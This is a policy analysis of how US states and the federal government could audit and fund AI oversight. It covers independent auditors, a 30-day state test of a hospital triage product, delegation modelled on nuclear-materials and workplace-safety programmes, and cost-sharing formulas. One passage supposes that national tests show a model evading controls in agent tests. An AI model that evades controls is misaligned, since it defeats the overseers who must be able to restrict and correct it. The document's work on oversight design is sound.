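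The FRONTIER Act would help states the most, even those that object to its limits on state law, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit reports.

These proposals differ from the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and technology executives signed in September. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its terms. Each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, whose reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. The terms don't commit companies to sharing these reports with any government, and they set no standard for the audit. The Associated Press points out that developers can also restrict what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

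### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor has a conflict of interest when the developer it audits pays it, and this conflict is worse than usual in frontier AI because there are so few clients. If five developers each hire a different firm, a firm that upsets its client could lose all its frontier work.

Good evidence on the remedies comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report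 falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants in this group cut their pollution.

The experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's safety decisions. Still, a state could adopt all the changes. Developers would pay into a fund, the state would assign an auditor from an approved list, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Auditors' fees should not depend on what they find, and auditors should not sell advice to the companies they audit.

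Assigning auditors at random would be less practical when only a handful of firms are qualified and some already work for the developers. A state could instead rotate auditors every few years and exclude any firm that recently had a contract with the developer. This would sometimes mean using a less experienced auditor, which is worth accepting when checking whether a company kept its promises. For the hardest biology tests, though, the national evaluator is probably a better choice than an inexperienced private firm.

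A fund would pay for an independent auditor, but a developer could still accept the assigned auditor and show it very little. The law should therefore also give the auditor a right to the records it needs and require the auditor to tell the regulator if the developer withholds any.

### Thirty days to judge a new model

Suppose a company sells hospitals a phone service that advises callers to go to the emergency department, book an appointment or stay at home. The company tells the state health department that it will switch the service to a newly released frontier model in 30 days. The department can order hospitals to keep the old version. It wants to know how often the new one would tell a caller with an emergency to stay at home, and it will not accept a rate above 1%.

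Suppose also that several states already share 300 private emergency cases, for which doctors have agreed on the right advice. The department could work to this timetable:

- **Days 1 to 4:** It gets access to the complete product, including the company's instructions to the model, because the same model may behave differently in another product.
- **Days 5 to 7:** It runs the old and new versions on every case, several times each.
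- **Days 8 to 16:** Two nurses read the answers and mark any that would leave an emergency untreated.
- **Days 17 to 24:** The company replies to the findings, and the department repeats any disputed cases.
- **Days 25 to 30:** The department decides and tells the hospitals.

If the new version makes no dangerous mistake in any of the 300 cases, the department can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This follows from the rule of thumb that, after n cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Running each case five times shows whether the advice is consistent, but n is still 300 because the repeats are not new cases. The result applies only to callers who resemble those in the test.

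If the new version gets six cases wrong, its measured error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 0.7% and 4.3%. The department cannot be sure that the product exceeds its limit. But if the old version did better, the department still has a good reason to keep it while testing more cases.

Without an existing test set, the department would have to write one. If two doctors each spent half an hour on every case, 300 cases would take 300 hours in total. Four doctors working on little else could finish in about two weeks.

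| Design | What the department could have by day 30 | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| National evaluator passes on findings | A summary of cyber, biological and chemical risks, if the evaluator has already tested the model | How well the product advises callers |
| Common test set | An estimated rate of dangerous advice, if the cases already exist | Whether the model has rare faults or hidden dangerous capabilities |
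| Verification organisation | An existing audit of the developer, or early findings from a firm already under contract | How well the product advises callers, unless the department commissioned that test |
| Regional office | A pass or fail against the national standard, with notes on how the hospital uses the product | Anything the standard leaves out |

The national summary would still be useful. If it showed that the model had evaded controls in agent tests, the department could tell hospitals not to connect the product to patient records or other systems. But the results would arrive too late if the national evaluator took the full 30 days to share them. The sharing agreement should therefore require the evaluator to send a short summary within five days whenever a state regulator has a decision pending.

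Thirty days is enough time to find a reason to stop the switch, but not to establish that the product is safe in every hospital. If the tests found no serious fault, the department could allow the new version on condition that, for the first month, a nurse checks every call in which it advises the caller to stay at home. The department should also require notice of any later model change and repeat the tests, since the first results would not apply to the replacement.

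## Delegating oversight to states under national audit

If many states start testing hospital AI products, some will do it well and others badly. In older fields, the US government has handled this by delegating work to states and auditing the results. It sets a standard, and states that want to run the programme apply. National officials check a state's laws, staff and procedures before handing over the work. They review the programme regularly and can take the work back if the state does it badly. States take part by choice because Congress cannot order them to. Germany's Länder, by contrast, had asked the federal government to keep AI supervision but were given it anyway.

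The American programmes for radioactive materials and workplace safety follow this model. A third programme, for scales and fuel pumps, gets a similar result with a shared test certificate. Their record suggests that states could check many AI products in use, but should not test unreleased frontier models.

### Radioactive materials

Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1959, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transfer to a state the regulation of most medical and industrial uses of radioactive materials, such as treating cancer and inspecting welds. The NRC keeps control of nuclear reactors and fuel facilities in every state.

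The NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* describes how a state applies to become one. The governor sends a letter of intent, followed by the state's laws, regulations and procedures, details of its qualified staff, and a draft agreement. NRC staff assess whether the programme is "adequate" to protect public health and safety and "compatible" with the national one. After a public comment period, the NRC's chairman and the governor sign the agreement, and the licences pass to the state.

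States benefit from joining because they keep the licence fees, and most already had some of the necessary staff from regulating X-ray machines. Connecticut became the 40th Agreement State in September 2025 (ExchangeMonitor, *Connecticut becomes the 40th NRC agreement state*, 2025), and in May 2026 the NRC proposed to make Indiana the 41st. In March 2026 the Agreement States oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 radioactive material licences, or 89%, including 1,563 in California and 29 in Vermont (NRC, *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses*, 2026).

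The NRC normally reviews each state every four years under its Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP). A team of three to eight people reads documents, spends a week on site and accompanies the state's inspectors. The NRC's *Introduction to the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* lists five indicators that the teams use for every programme. Each indicator has a plausible counterpart for AI products.

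| IMPEP indicator | Possible counterpart for AI products |
|---|---|
| Technical staffing and training | Whether the state has enough inspectors who can run the tests |
| Status of the inspection programme | How many inspections are overdue |
| Technical quality of inspections | Whether inspectors find the faults that a national reviewer finds |
| Technical quality of licensing decisions | Whether the test results support the state's approvals and refusals |
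| Quality of the response to incidents and allegations | How quickly the state investigates and warns others |

Four further indicators apply where relevant. They cover legislation and regulations, the evaluation of sealed sources and devices, low-level waste, and uranium recovery.

The team reports its findings to a board of senior NRC managers and one Agreement State representative, and the board's chair makes the final decision. The board can rate a state's programme adequate, adequate but in need of improvement, or inadequate. It decides separately whether the programme is compatible with the national system, so a programme can protect the public well and still be incompatible. A state with a weak programme may face closer monitoring or probation. The NRC can also suspend or end the agreement after notice and a hearing, or act immediately in an emergency if the state does not (U.S. Code,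 *Title 42, §2021*).

State officials serve on the review teams, which also assess the NRC's own regional programmes. This should make the ratings fairer, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program* (2020) showed that state officials made up only about a quarter of the average team. Only 37% of the 46 state officials who took part between 2014 and 2019 did so more than once, so few built up much experience.

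The inspector general still considered IMPEP "generally efficient and effective". The main criticism was that the NRC planned to review its own offices as a single programme but had not finished the guidance. The NRC had not decided who would lead these reviews or how state reviewers would see sensitive licensing data. The inspector general recommended finishing the guidance. NRC managers generally agreed and planned the first combined review for 2021.

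An undercover test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, exposed a more serious weakness. The GAO reported in 2016 that it had applied for licences for three fictitious companies, obtained one, and used it to arrange orders for a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. The NRC and the states later revised their guidance on checking new applicants. Scheduled reviews mostly show how a regulator treats honest applicants, so auditors also need undercover tests.

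The NRC estimated IMPEP's budget for 2021 at $4 million. With 10 to 12 reviews a year, that is roughly $330,000 to $400,000 each. The federal government could afford a similar scheme for AI, but $4 million is two-fifths of CAISI's annual budget, so CAISI would need more money to take on the work.

### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets states enforce their own workplace safety rules under a plan approved by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A state's programme must be "at least as effective" as the federal one, so it can be stricter. The federal government can pay up to half the programme's cost, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases State Plan reviews*.

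State inspectors act under state law, not delegated federal authority. But a state without an approved plan generally cannot enforce its own safety standard on a hazard that a federal standard already covers, as the Supreme Court held in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992). States that want control over these rules therefore have a strong reason to seek approval. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2013) counted 22 states and territories that ran their own enforcement programmes, while OSHA handled enforcement directly in the other 34.

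The "at least as effective" test is hard to apply without a good measure of effectiveness. In March 2011 the Labor Department's inspector general concluded that OSHA had not determined whether state plans met the test. The audit, *OSHA Has Not Determined if State OSH Programs Are at Least as Effective*, covered OSHA's monitoring of all 27 plans then in operation, including those that protected only public employees.

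Nevada's plan shows how monitoring can miss a failing programme. OSHA's monitoring reports on Nevada were favourable while the press was sharply criticising the state's handling of 25 workplace deaths. OSHA then found significant problems in a special review of how the programme operated. It responded by reviewing individual case files on site in other states as well.

In its *Response to OIG's Draft Audit Report* (2011), OSHA agreed with the intent of the inspector general's recommendations but doubted that a system of measures alone could define effectiveness. That concern is reasonable, because a state can complete every planned inspection and still overlook hazards. Death counts are a poor measure in a small state, which could record seven one year and thirteen the next by chance. Reviewing case files avoids some of these problems because a reviewer can see what the inspector missed.

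The problem also dated back to at least 1976, when GAO's *States' Protection of Workers Needs Improvement* warned that states with approved plans could use weaker legal powers, standards and procedures than OSHA's. GAO's 2013 report concluded that OSHA could still respond better to struggling state programmes.

Taking work back from a state is difficult because OSHA has to follow a formal procedure and replace the state's inspectors. Partial measures have proved more practical. After budget cuts weakened Hawaii's programme, the state agreed in 2012 to let OSHA temporarily take over some of its enforcement. In 2022 OSHA proposed to withdraw its final approval of Arizona's plan, partly because the state had been slow to adopt federal standards, but it dropped the proposal the next year after Arizona made changes. The threat seems to have helped, though resolving the matter took most of a year.

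### Scales and fuel pumps

The National Type Evaluation Program spares states from repeating the same technical test. The National Conference on Weights and Measures runs the program. It is a non-profit association of state and local officials, industry representatives and others. NIST publishes the technical requirements in Handbook 44, which most states have adopted as law.

Suppose a manufacturer designs a new supermarket scale and sends a sample to an authorised laboratory, which may belong to a state. The laboratory checks the design against the handbook, including whether heat or cold affects the readings. If the sample passes, the association issues a certificate of conformance, which most states accept. Because the certificate covers the design, an inspector in Ohio can test a shop's scale with known weights without repeating the temperature tests.

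No national office audits the states under this programme, so it is mutual recognition rather than delegation. It is still a useful precedent for AI oversight because the same AI model can run inside thousands of products.

The certificate is limited because it rests on a sample, and later units may be built differently. If a manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor that drifts only in cold weather, an inspector with test weights is unlikely to notice. The association, which is private and has no inspector general, recognised this problem itself and now requires manufacturers of devices sensitive to such conditions to have outside auditors check that production still matches the certified design.

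An AI certificate would have a similar problem, since a developer can change a model overnight without changing its name. The certificate should identify the exact version tested and stop applying after any change that could affect the results.

### Which AI tasks states could take on

Delegation works best when the test standard is stable, states have enough trained staff, each case belongs to one state, and inspectors can access the product.

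Inspectors of radioactive materials can rely on measurements that mean the same thing every year, but tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models change much faster. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) warns that AI systems may move outside fixed legal definitions as their capabilities change. A narrower product test can be more stable. For example, inspectors may replace some of the questions they use to test a hospital phone service, but the service should still send a caller with a suspected heart attack to the emergency department.

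States already employ hospital inspectors, insurance examiners and school officials, who could learn to run such product tests, but few states could recruit a team to assess cyberattacks or biological weapons. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) studies how Congress handled earlier technologies and identifies the need to gather scarce expertise in one place as a major reason for federal control, with examples including drug approval and nuclear energy. It finds the case for federal AI regulation strongest for model development.

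Frontier models also cannot be divided among states like licences for radioactive materials. An Agreement State has an average of 373 licences, each covering particular users, whereas Khan counted only about five frontier developers in the whole country. If the federal government delegated supervision to the states where developers are based, California would do much of the supervising for the whole country. Delegating it to the states where customers live would lead fifty states to test the same models.

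The last obstacle is access to unreleased models. A state can require a hospital to let an inspector test its phone service, but it has no comparable routine access to a developer's unreleased model. Secrecy law makes some tests harder still. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone creates it, even from public sources. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this rule could apply to a model's answers. A state tester who got a weapon design from a model might therefore be holding classified information. The act lets states license hospital radiation equipment, but it could also override some state rules on nuclear information from AI.

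The table applies the four conditions to five tasks. "Delegate" means a state would do the work for the national programme. A state could still act under its own laws.

| Task | Stable standard | Trained state staff | Separable local cases | Access | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an unreleased frontier model | No | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Testing a released model for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Partly | Rarely | No | Limited by safeguards and secrecy | No |
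| Checking whether a developer follows its safety framework | Partly | In a few states | No | Needs a legal right to records | No, though states can enforce their own laws |
| Checking an AI product in a hospital or school | Yes, for narrow tests | Yes, with training | Yes | Yes, through licensing or purchasing rules | Yes |
| Investigating a local AI incident | Partly | Yes, with expert help | Mostly | Users have some records and developers have the rest | Yes, with national support |

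The result of a product check may still depend on the underlying model. If inspectors in several states find the same fault, they should report it to the national evaluator, which can find out whether the model is the cause. The national evaluator would test the model and state inspectors would check how it works in each place, a division of work similar to that in the weights and measures programme.

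### A trial in hospitals

A trial could start with hospital products that advise patients. The federal government would first set a minimum test and the conditions states must meet to participate. These might include having three trained inspectors, legal power to stop a hospital from using a product, and a secure connection to the shared test cases. National reviewers would run the first few tests alongside state staff before letting the staff work alone.

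The reviewers should then repeat a random sample of each state's approvals. Suppose a state makes 400 approvals a year and overlooks a serious fault in a tenth of them. If reviewers repeat ten approvals and always recognise the fault, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they repeat 30, the chance rises to 96%. But if only one approval in fifty is wrong, repeating 30 would reveal a mistake about 45% of the time, so a clean sample cannot prove that a state makes no mistakes. The reviewers could also submit a product with a known fault, as GAO has done.

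A national government can take oversight back from a state only if it can still do the work itself. The NRC still regulates 1,824 licences itself, and OSHA has its own inspectors. CAISI has no network of hospital inspectors, so the federal government would need a small team for states that did not join or lost their approval. In an emergency, that team could take over the most dangerous products first and leave the rest with the state.

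The federal government also has less to offer the states than it did in 1959, when Congress added section 274. The NRC's predecessor could transfer powers that federal law had largely kept from the states. States already regulate hospitals and can test AI products without federal permission, so they would need another reason to accept federal audits. Training, access to private test cases and timely summaries of CAISI's findings would probably be more useful to them than a new legal title.

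### Proposals and their critics

In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein proposes several ways for states to help carry out national AI policy. Congress could fund safety testing at state level or let state attorneys general enforce a federal AI law. It could also use conditional preemption, under which federal law displaces a state's rules unless the state joins the federal programme. Rubenstein offers these as illustrations rather than a finished scheme. He thinks a large programme is unlikely soon but smaller ones are politically feasible.

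The suggestion that Congress pay for state safety testing makes sense for AI products used in hospitals and schools. It would be a poor use of money to have states test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, because a state laboratory would still lack access and staff with security clearances.

Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a simpler form of shared enforcement. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers feared that states would adopt different labelling rules, while state leaders feared weak national rules and distant enforcement. Congress responded with strict national rules that states could enforce but not change. A similar law could let states check whether AI companies had published required safety information. Officials would not need a laboratory for this, so a formal application and regular audits would probably be excessive.

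Other proposals would divide responsibility between federal and state governments rather than delegate part of a national programme. ARI would allow federal law to displace state law only under a strong federal framework, and only for specific model-level functions such as testing for catastrophic risks, certification and the accreditation of evaluators. David Beier, a former White House domestic policy adviser, would give the federal government the main role in cybersecurity and weapons risks but leave the local effects of data centres to the states (The Regulatory Review, *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under either plan, states would use their own authority, which a federal agency could not withdraw after a poor review, but bad work by a state might go unnoticed.

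Critics of delegation worry that states will resist national policy from inside the programme. Rubenstein accepts this risk, but he also cites the legal scholars Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken, who argue that such resistance can expose bad federal rules. A state that refuses to use a flawed hospital test may help everyone if it explains the flaw and reports its results. Nevada's case was different, because OSHA's monitoring reports had contained no warning that the programme was in trouble.

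The federal government could also abuse its power over the states. Rubenstein notes that presidents can demand concessions when a state needs a federal waiver renewed. An administration that disliked a state's frontier AI law might similarly threaten to withdraw the state's approval to inspect hospital products. This risk is serious while the Justice Department has a task force to fight state AI laws. The agreement should therefore list the grounds for withdrawal, require a hearing except in emergencies, and forbid reviewers from considering state laws outside the programme. Officials from other states should make up half of each review team and have votes on the board that decides the rating.

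## Sharing the cost between levels of government

National testing, shared test cases and trained state inspectors cost money every year, and the government that pays is often not the one that benefits most. Current spending is small, and most of the larger sums in the United States are only proposed.

### What governments spend on evaluation

Budget figures for CAISI are easy to confuse because they come from different stages of the American budget process. The president requests money for the coming fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. Congress may authorise a programme to receive up to a given sum, but an authorisation provides no money. An agency can normally spend only what Congress then appropriates.

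| Annual sum for CAISI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $5 million | Half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million | Proposed authorisation in the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
| $100 million | Proposed authorisation for 2027–2029 in the Great American AI Act draft |

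None of these figures shows what CAISI spent. The congressional statement on the 2026 appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, allots "up to" $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Transformer's total of about $15 million for the year includes the loan, which CAISI may have to repay out of later budgets.

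The administration's $27 million request includes $11 million more for evaluating American and foreign systems, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The administration made the request in April and in June told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so part of the money is for work it has since mostly halted.

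The $100 million would also pay for running the licensing scheme for private auditors, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists among the centre's duties under the draft. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to H.R. 9363 for the same sum but withdrew it. FedScoop reports that he thought it was too early to know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer also points to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

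Congress had not passed any regular appropriations bills when fiscal 2027 began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels after that as unsettled. CAISI might also have to grow while its parent agency, NIST, shrinks. The president's request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that drop comes from one-off projects that have ended, but the cut is still about 28% without them.

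Canada's 2024 budget gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* (2026) reports that Australia committed about A$30 million to set up its institute.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks. New York has raised $55 million in donations and capital for the centre, a surprisingly large sum for a state and more than five times CAISI's annual appropriation. But the $55 million is not an annual budget, and capital usually pays for buildings and equipment rather than salaries. The centre will also need access to unreleased models, which funding alone cannot secure.

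Evaluation receives a tiny share of public spending on AI. In the same budget round as the $27 million request for CAISI, the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 1,700 times the CAISI request. The government also pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, according to Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Canada's 2024 budget gave its safety institute a larger share, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package. Computers cost far more than evaluators, so a small share does not prove that evaluation is underfunded, but a government could double its evaluation budget with very little effect on the rest of its AI spending.

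### Four ways to pay

An annual national appropriation suits frontier testing because the whole country benefits and pays. The evaluator also has no financial reason to please developers. But whoever controls the budget can influence what the evaluator tests, as the clause about "American values" shows, and the money may arrive late or not at all. Congress could make the funding steadier by appropriating several years at once. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise three years of funding, but Roll Call reports that it would also end CAISI's authorities three years after enactment. That end date could discourage experts from leaving well-paid private jobs to work there.

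Contributions from states make an evaluator less dependent on any single government, but they are less stable. Suppose ten states each pay $4 million towards a $40 million evaluator. If two leave, the others have to pay $5 million each, which may persuade a third to go. A state that leaves still benefits when the evaluator finds a hazard and the developer fixes it. Withholding warnings from that state would endanger its residents and perhaps those of the remaining members. A better safeguard is a commitment of four or five years, with two years' notice before withdrawal.

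With a matching grant, the national government pays a fixed share of what a state spends. The state keeps control of the work, and both levels have a reason to check that it is worth the money. But a cut at either level can shrink the other's contribution. For example, NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership funds centres that advise small manufacturers, with matching money from states, customers' fees and other sources. The president's 2027 request would end the $175 million programme and require the centres to support themselves, while the House bill would keep its funding at the same level, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. A state that relied on a matching grant to hire AI inspectors could face the same uncertainty every year.

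Governments can also charge developers. From January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to pay proportional assessments towards the cost of its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). A developer that has not paid its share is not allowed to develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York, according to PolicyRisk. MultiState points out that California's law has no such fee.

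How the cost is divided matters a great deal when so few companies pay. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and five developers have annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion. Under an equal split, each pays $1 million. Under a split by revenue, the largest pays $3 million and the smallest $50,000. Splitting by revenue is easier on a new company, but it makes the office dependent on one or two payers. If the largest left New York, the other four would together have to pay another $3 million.

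A compulsory fee protects an evaluator's independence better than letting a developer hire its own auditor, because the developer cannot take its money elsewhere. The fee can still give the industry influence if companies help to set the terms. Drug companies' fees have paid for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines since 1992, and the agency negotiates review targets with the industry every five years. The fees helped the agency hire reviewers and work faster, but critics worry that the arrangement puts too much weight on speed. The law should set a frontier AI fee by formula, and developers should not be able to negotiate which tests it funds.

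When fees fund the office, New York's taxpayers no longer bear the cost of work that helps other states, so the state has less reason to do too little of it. The state also has less reason to keep the office's costs down, though a legal limit on total fees would help.

New York's fee does not clearly pay for evaluation. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the fee is meant to cover the cost of administering the disclosure duties. The Binghamton centre may therefore have to rely on donations and the state budget once its first $55 million is spent. It should publish its donors' names and refuse money from companies whose models it tests.

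Different tasks need different sources of funding. The national budget should pay for frontier testing, perhaps with a national fee on developers to recover part of the cost. Matching grants make more sense for state checks of AI products in hospitals and schools, since these checks help both the state that runs them and its neighbours.

### How much the national government should match

Economists recommend setting the matching rate so that the national government's share of the cost equals the share of the benefit that goes to people outside the state. Suppose a state spends x on testing, which brings the country a total benefit of B(x), and a share s of that benefit goes to other states.

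Without a grant, the state counts only the benefit to its own residents, (1 − s) × B(x). It keeps spending until one more dollar brings them only one dollar of benefit:

(1 − s) × B′(x) = 1

Here B′(x) is the extra benefit to the whole country from one more dollar of testing. The country would do best if the state kept spending until B′(x) = 1. If s = 0.9, the state stops spending when another dollar would still bring the country ten dollars of benefit.

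Now let the national government pay a share m of the cost. Each dollar of testing costs the state only 1 − m, so it continues until:

(1 − s) × B′(x) = 1 − m

Setting m equal to s makes B′(x) = 1, which holds at the level that is best for the country. The national government then adds s/(1 − s) dollars for each state dollar. At s = 0.9, it pays 90 cents of each dollar spent and the state pays 10 cents, so it adds nine dollars for each state dollar.

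The same rate also discourages wasteful tests. Suppose a state could run two tests that cost $500,000 each, and other states would get nine-tenths of the benefit from each. One is worth $2 million to the country, including $200,000 to the state. The other is worth only $400,000 to the country, including $40,000 to the state.

| National share of the cost | Cost to the state of each test | Useful test, worth $200,000 to the state | Wasteful test, worth $40,000 to the state |
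|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 50% | $250,000 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 90% | $50,000 | Runs | Rejects |
| 95% | $25,000 | Runs | Runs |

A test of a frontier model has even larger spillovers. With fifty states of equal size, each receives 2% of the benefit, so s = 0.98 and the national government would add $49 for each state dollar. At that rate, it is simpler for the national government to pay the whole bill. If a fifth of the benefit of checking a school product goes to other states, the right match is 25 cents for each state dollar. Federal grants cover up to half the cost of state workplace safety plans, but they are not based on such a calculation.

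Nobody can measure s precisely, and a state that wants a larger grant has an incentive to exaggerate it. The rule also assumes that the grant has no upper limit. If the national government matches only the first $1 million, the grant gives a state that already spends more no incentive to do extra testing. A budget limit is reasonable, but the government should set it high enough that most states do not reach it.

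### Two formulas in use

The matching rule takes no account of whether a state can afford its share. Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, adjusts for this. The federal government pays a larger share of the cost in poorer states under a standard formula:

federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income / national income)²

Both incomes are averages per person. The federal share cannot fall below 50% or rise above 83%.

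| State income compared with the national average | Share from the formula | Share after the limits | Federal dollars for each state dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83.8% | 83% | $4.88 |
| 80% | 71.2% | 71.2% | $2.47 |
| 100% | 55% | 55% | $1.22 |
| 120% | 35.2% | 50% | $1.00 |

Because the formula squares the ratio, a moderate difference in income makes a large difference to the state's share of the cost. A state with 80% of average income pays 28.8% of the cost, compared with 45% for an average state. The minimum protects states with incomes more than about 5% above the average.

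Medicaid's formula would work poorly for AI testing if governments copied it unchanged. A test in a rich state protects people elsewhere as much as one in a poor state, yet the rich state would get only one federal dollar for each dollar it spent, while the poor state would get more. Governments could instead base the matching rate on how much a test benefits people in other states, and give poor states a separate fixed grant to help with their share. Every state would then have the right incentive to run another test, though governments would have to agree on both the rate and the grant.

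Germany's Königstein key determines how much each state pays towards costs that the states have already agreed to share. The states adopted it in 1949 to finance research institutions, and they still use it for many joint costs. Each state's contribution is based two-thirds on its share of tax revenue and one-third on its share of the population.

Suppose three states share an evaluator that costs $100 million a year, and split the cost by a formula that gives tax revenue a weight of two-thirds and population a weight of one-third. Northland has 10 million people and $60 billion in tax revenue, Midland has 6 million and $25 billion, and Southland has 4 million and $15 billion. That gives Northland 60% of the revenue and 50% of the people, so it pays 56.7% of the cost, or $56.7 million a year.

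| State | Share of tax revenue | Share of population | Payment under the key | Payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 60% | 50% | $56.7 million | $5.67 |
| Midland | 25% | 30% | $26.7 million | $4.44 |
| Southland | 15% | 20% | $16.7 million | $4.17 |

If shares depended only on population, every resident would pay $5 and Southland's bill would rise to $20 million. The key instead charges more to states with more to tax. It does not set how many votes each state gets, and Northland may well expect more influence in return for paying more than half the money. The states should therefore agree on the votes before they agree on the key.

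Governments can combine the matching rule with the key. If the three states have 40% of the country's population, and benefits are proportional to population, 60% of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. The national government should then pay $60 million. The key would divide the remaining $40 million into about $22.7 million for Northland, $10.7 million for Midland and $6.7 million for Southland.

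### Shared computing programmes

Governments have more experience of sharing the cost of computers than of sharing evaluators. These shared computers are mostly for research and business, and some could train advanced models as well as test them.

| Programme | Who pays | Who gets time on the machines | Reserved share for safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI factories | The Union pays up to half the cost of the AI supercomputers; participating countries pay most of the rest | Researchers, startups and other companies across Europe, plus users chosen by the host countries | None known |
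| European AI gigafactories (planned) | Mostly private investors, with money from the Union and member states | The owners' customers, plus public users in return for the public money | None known |
| California's CalCompute (planned) | The state, possibly with private donations | Startups, academic researchers and nonprofits | None in SB 53 |
| New York's Empire AI | The state, member universities and private donors | Researchers at member institutions | None known |
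| Canada's national and regional programmes | Mainly the national government | Small companies get help with computing costs; access to the planned supercomputer is less clear | None known |

The AI factories tie access to funding most clearly. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys the supercomputers with the host countries, and the Union's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost. If the Union pays for half of a machine in Finland, users from across Europe get half of the computing time. This stops the host country from reserving the whole machine for its own universities and lets taxpayers elsewhere see what their money bought.

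The gigafactories will be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Under rules adopted in January 2026, the Union can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the participating member states must at least match its contribution. If both pay 17%, private investors have to provide the remaining 66%. They will want most of the computing time for paying customers, so any time for public evaluators needs to be in the contract before construction starts.

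CalCompute does not face this problem yet because it has no computers. Under SB 53, the project depends on the legislature appropriating money for it, though the University of California may also accept private donations if it hosts the project. New York is further ahead. Empire AI began in 2024 with more than $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state, and its computers are at the University at Buffalo. The amended RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, appears to exempt the consortium, according to BillTrack50's summary. If so, New York could be paying for a machine that trains a frontier model outside the state's own safety rules, which makes it more important to reserve a share of the machine for evaluation.

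Canada plans to build a supercomputer by 2031 and to help smaller companies with computing costs through its Compute Access Fund, according to *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the national industry department (ISED). The national government's development agencies run a separate C$200 million programme, started in 2024, that helps companies in each region develop and adopt AI. It gives provinces no right to computing time. Under an older arrangement for university equipment, a national foundation typically pays 40%, the province 40% and other partners 20%. A province that paid 40% of the cost of an AI computer could reasonably ask for some of its computing time for the province's health or education regulators.

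The United States may also get a national programme. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish a National AI Research Resource.

Reserving time for evaluation on a shared university machine would take little away from other users. On a machine with 10,000 AI chips, 1% of the time is equivalent to 100 chips running all year. State evaluators could use this time to test open-weight models and to run repeated tests of agents, which can take many hours. Any time they had not booked a week ahead could go back to other users. Classified tests would still need the national evaluator's secure computers, as would tests that require the weights of an unreleased model, which developers are unlikely to put on a shared machine.

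### How cost-sharing goes wrong

The most common failure is assigning a duty without funding it. Germany's Länder have to supervise AI in their own public bodies, although they asked the federal government to do it or pay for it. American states can create the same problem for themselves. Each incident office will need someone who can act on a report at any hour. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and training. At $150,000 each, that is $750,000 a year, excluding the cost of investigations. A legislature that creates such a duty should publish an estimate like this and name the source of the money. A 1995 US law requires Congress to consider the cost of many duties it places on states, but not to pay for them.

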